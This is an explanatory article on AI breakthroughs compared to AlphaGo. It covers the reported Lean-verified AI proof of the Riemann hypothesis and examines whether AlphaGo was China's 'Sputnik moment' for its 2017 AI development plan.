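*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

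and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, those with a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½. If so, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close to its expected value as it possibly could.

The result surprised people who had recorded their expectations beforehand. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. These earlier statements are better evidence of surprise than the recollections about Go, which people offered after the news.

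Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. Such a proof could mislead mainly by proving a subtly different statement or by exploiting a fault in the checking software. Volunteers tested for both within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that two separate tools matched the theorem to a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Several independently written programs then checked the proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The communities concluded that the proof is correct.

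Understanding the proof is taking longer. Alpöge's own attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo used AI models to write a 265-page guide, but the 22 November draft relies on 13 statements that it does not prove. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in an edition meant for reading. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the shorter edition passed all his checks too. But the code does not explain the proof, and the Clay Institute expects the path to human understanding to be "arduous".

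Mathematicians have recently done something similar with a smaller result. In early October, OpenAI released 372 papers, and the Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson (2026) replied in *The Mathocalypse* that the group did not speak for the whole field. One of the papers ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Within weeks, Ben Green of Oxford obtained a simpler proof by talking to an OpenAI model, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened it to three pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes an emerging competition to find the shortest and simplest version.

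### Why there is no single match to win

In an interview with Live Science, Buzzard compared AI in mathematics with the history of chess. He said that chess programs became good and kept improving, but that people could say something interesting had happened only when one beat the best human. At the time of the interview, he thought AI was still doing things that mathematicians already knew how to do.

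Mathematics has no world champion, so it is harder to say when an AlphaGo moment has arrived. A system can be better than everyone at one problem and useless on the next. Whoever announces the results can also choose which problems to talk about, a choice DeepMind did not have with AlphaGo's match in Seoul. In September, OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and a few others, and announced a solution to only one of the Millennium problems.

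The Riemann proof is less open to this objection. Yudkowsky argues that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis for decades as the problem to watch, whereas one could reasonably suspect that the famous problems AI solved earlier happened to be easy for it. Nobody knows how many other problems Claude failed to solve, but those failures would not make this success less impressive.

Proving theorems is only part of what mathematicians do. The Algorithmic Bridge reported that, after an earlier set of results, Noam Brown of OpenAI said "we still haven't solved math", because the company's Astra model was not building new branches of the subject. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, worries about what people lose when machines do the proving. In *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times,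 he said that the effort of solving a problem teaches mathematicians something, and compared using AI to having a machine lift weights for you at the gym.

No prominent mathematician seems to have called any of these results an "AlphaGo moment for math". Those who made a comparison tended to choose chess, but they meant different things by it. Lichtman used it to describe one surprising proof. Buzzard said AI had yet to reach the equivalent of Deep Blue's win in mathematics, and Buckmaster declared in September 2026 that it had.

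## China's "Sputnik moment"

A "Sputnik moment" occurs when a rival's technical success shocks a country into a national effort. The phrase describes competition between countries, whereas comparisons with Deep Blue and AlphaGo are about machines competing with human experts. Many writers say that AlphaGo's victories were China's Sputnik moment. Whether they are right depends more on what the Chinese government did afterwards, and whether it had already planned to do it, than on the games.

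The phrase goes back to October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans watched it cross the night sky and listened to its radio signals. The US government founded NASA, funded science and mathematics teaching, and landed astronauts on the Moon 12 years after Sputnik. In *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), the policy analyst Gregory Allen argued that Sputnik frightened Americans because they learned at the same time that rocketry was a critical technology and that they were behind in it.

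### Ke Jie in Wuzhen

AlphaGo played its last match in May 2017, against Ke Jie, a 19-year-old from China then ranked first in the world. Google and DeepMind held the event with the China Go Association and the Chinese government in Wuzhen, a town west of Shanghai. Five Chinese professionals also played a game as a team against the program. Before his first game, Ke wrote in a letter that "the future belongs to AI", according to Quartz. He lost all three games, and DeepMind announced AlphaGo's retirement on the last day, 27 May, as the American Go Association (2017) reported.

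Few people in China could watch the event. Three journalists told Quartz that the authorities had ordered their organisations not to broadcast it live. A Shanghai streaming company had already sent staff to Wuzhen and called them back when the order came on 19 May. One publication could not mention Google at all, while another could name it but not write about its products. Censors also blocked Google's own broadcast, according to Mcdonald (2017) of the Associated Press. Martin (2017) reported in *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* that fans complained angrily online.

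The Chinese government helped to host the match, then stopped most of its citizens from watching it. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, suggested in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) that officials may have worried about national pride. The orders about naming Google suggest that the company also concerned them. The blackout weakens the comparison with Sputnik, which Americans could see in the sky. Lee Sedol's match a year earlier fits better in this respect, because it drew a huge Chinese audience.

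### The plan of July 2017

On 20 July 2017, less than two months after Ke's defeat, China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*, give these targets:

| Year | Goal for AI in China | Size of the core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan |
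| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | Be the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan |

Ding cites a market research estimate of about 15 billion yuan for 2017, so the industry would have had to grow tenfold in three years to meet the first target.

### Where the claim comes from

The New York Times reported the plan on the day of its release, in an article that AI Business (2017) reprinted as *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030*. Two unnamed professors who had advised the government told the newspaper that Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016 had deeply affected Chinese politicians. The article then described the Wuzhen match and added that "the event" had opened the way for new funding as "a sort of Sputnik moment for China". The article attributes this view to the professors but does not quote them, so "Sputnik"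 may be the reporter's word. It is also unclear whether "the event" was the Lee Sedol match or the Wuzhen match.

Later writers dropped the hedges. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) cited the Times in stating that the Go defeats had "led China to a Sputnik moment". Two weeks after the Times article, a piece on the website of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called AlphaGo the second Sputnik and relied on the same two professors (CNAS, 2017). In March 2018, Ding put "Sputnik moment" in quotation marks and attributed the words to the professors. All three accounts go back to the Times article, so they don't confirm it independently.

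In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, described start-ups changing their business or just their name to join the AI boom. He wrote that Chinese investors supplied 48% of the world's AI venture funding in 2017. This is better evidence about entrepreneurs and investors, the people he worked with, than about ministers. He also conceded that the excitement in China "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik".

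Writers disagree about which match delivered the shock. Allen dated it to Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016, while the South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’* dated it to Ke's in 2017. Kai-Fu Lee dated China's "artificial intelligence fever" to 2016 but opened his story with Ke's match. The date matters because the government did a lot of planning between the two matches.

### What the government had already planned

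| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The State Council includes AI in its "Internet Plus" policy |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol; AI appears in China's 13th Five-Year Plan |
| 23 May 2016 | The government announces a three-year "Internet Plus" AI plan |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 scientific "megaprojects", without AI |
| 1 September 2016 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering sets up an expert committee for "AI 2.0" |
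| October 2016 | The Obama administration publishes the first of three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | AI 2.0 becomes the 16th megaproject |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| 8 July 2017 | The State Council completes its AI plan, released on 20 July |

AI was on the government's agenda before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, though not near the top. It was the 11th item under Internet Plus, a policy for spreading internet technology through the economy, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*. Data Science Central dates AI's appearance in the Five-Year Plan to the same month as the match, so the match had little time to prompt its inclusion.

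Xinhua's *China rolls out three-year program for AI growth* (2016) reported the three-year plan about ten weeks after the match. The plan's drafters presented it as a way to carry out the 2015 policy, although the timing at first makes it look like a quick reaction. CSET's translation, *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, does not mention Go.

The 2017 plan owes more to AI 2.0. China's science ministry had commissioned the Academy of Engineering to draft a strategy for leading in AI by 2030, according to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016). Pan Yunhe, a member of the academy, set out the ideas in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016). He named the same five research areas that appear in the State Council's plan: learning from big data, combining the knowledge of crowds online, linking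 text with images and sound, joining human and machine intelligence, and building autonomous systems. Pan later headed the plan's advisory committee, according to CSET.

Ke's defeat came too late to have started the plan. By then the expert committee had existed for almost nine months, and the State Council completed the text only six weeks later. At most, the match helped officials get the plan approved or noticed.

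Lee Sedol's defeat came less than six months before the committee first met, early enough to have influenced the committee's work. It is harder to establish whether AI 2.0 was already under way before the defeat. A 2020 paper by Chinese AI researchers, covered by Synced (2020), labels the national plan "2015–2030", which hints at an earlier start, but no document from the time seems to confirm it.

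The American reports also came out after the committee had formed, so they cannot explain why the ministry wanted a strategy. They could still have influenced the strategy's content and urgency, and a government report is an easier model for another government's plan than a game of Go is. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese defence technology, said in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019) that the reports received more attention in China than in the United States. Chinese readers took them as a sign that Washington was about to launch a major national strategy, which it did not do at the time. The title of a 2017 CNAS article, *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a stronger claim. Ding reports that some analysts saw similarities between the documents, but he warns against assuming that Chinese officials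 react to events as Americans would.

### Cause, accelerant or story?

The argument that AlphaGo caused the plan rests on more than the two professors. In April 2016, researchers from the Chinese military took part in a workshop on what Lee Sedol's defeat meant for command and decision-making, according to Ding. The government's ambition also grew. In May 2016 it wanted China to draw level with other countries by 2018, but by September it had commissioned a strategy for leading in AI by 2030. (The 2017 plan quietly moved the date for drawing level to 2020.)

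AI was not on the list of megaprojects, a set of national scientific priorities published four months after the match. That is some evidence against this view, since one would expect AI to be on the list if AlphaGo had shocked the leadership as Sputnik shocked Washington. But ministries may have settled most of the list before the match, and they added AI within a year.

The State Council explains the plan in its opening part by citing other countries' AI strategies, slowing growth, an ageing population and national security. It does not mention Go or AlphaGo there. The omission is weak evidence against AlphaGo's influence, because the State Council had little reason to credit an American company, particularly one whose match the authorities had just kept off the air. Pan did discuss AlphaGo, but as one of several developments. He thought data, networks and social needs drove AI more than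 research did.

One could also argue that people attached the Sputnik story to the plan afterwards, since the government had motives that would have existed even if AlphaGo had lost. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) describes the plan as "not a moonshot" but a product of central planning, with a long list of aims and little detail on how to reach them. According to the paper, officials wanted AI to help with problems such as healthcare costs and city transport, and a science ministry that was losing influence wanted to stay relevant.

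The evidence best supports a view between these two, that AlphaGo sped up a policy already under way. In 2016, searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, peaked just after Lee Sedol's defeat. Scientists also used the match to promote AI development. A policy proposal in a Chinese science journal, *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (2016) ("Suggestions for developing China's AI technology and industry"), opened with the 4–1 result and then tied AI to industrial policies dating from 2015. Sputnik's effect was partly similar, since the United States already had a satellite programme in 1957.

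*This is China's Sputnik moment* (2023), a study by Bingchun Meng, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, draws on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang. Meng argues that international capital and the Chinese state have come to talk about AI in similar ways, while the politics of AI varies with government policy, the economics of the industry and the people involved. This similarity would help explain why the phrase suited both a venture capitalist and government advisers. The study does not try to settle what caused the 2017 plan.

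### From Sputnik to DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a language model that anyone could download, and the American investor Marc Andreessen called it a Sputnik moment, this time for the United States. US technology shares lost about $1 trillion, and the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% in a day, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*. Its author, Alice Han, was sceptical. R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests and was far cheaper to use, but she cited evidence that it did worse on practical tasks in private testing. She suggested that historians might choose AlphaGo's win in 2016 as the true Sputnik moment. American Affairs also described DeepSeek's advances as overstated, but argued that the reaction exposed American complacency about China.

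The American response is hard to attribute to DeepSeek. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on the day R1 came out, so the model cannot have prompted him. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said afterwards that R1 proved the decision right, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. As with Ke's defeat, people used a dramatic event to explain a policy that was already under way.

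*Beyond Sputnik*, a July 2026 article on the website of the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, rejected the comparison as Cold War thinking and preferred "DeepSeek Moment", which it defined as a label for China's "transformative, cost-effective technological breakthroughs". It contrasts the military rivalry behind Sputnik with Chinese research meant for civilian use and shared benefit. That contrast is oversimplified, because the State Council's 2017 plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and listed national defence among its uses. A DeepSeek moment also differs from an AlphaGo moment, because R1 became famous for rivalling American models at low cost, not for beating human experts.

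### Who gains from the race

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argues that American technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China because it serves them. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks, and that his company needed billions in public money. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Anthropic and Nvidia use the idea of a race to support opposite policies. Anthropic argues for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology abroad.

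Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded some of the policy groups it criticises, so it is not simply taking its funder's side. It accepts that some people who talk of a race sincerely believe in it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Allen made a similar case in 2017, before most of this lobbying. He pointed out that Chinese programmers regularly won international machine-learning competitions, and that the same technology could serve companies, armies and spies. Ding thought China was further behind, with about half of America's overall AI capability by his rough index.

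The story can be true even though companies profit from it, and the State Council did publish a date by which it wanted China to lead. The claim that China is racing specifically to build AGI is weaker. Transformer notes that the government's main AI strategy, AI+, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The current Five-Year Plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Chinese AI companies do talk about building AGI, but they invest far less in it than American companies do.

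Describing AI development as a race can also affect how people in China argue about safety. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance. At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said this had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.
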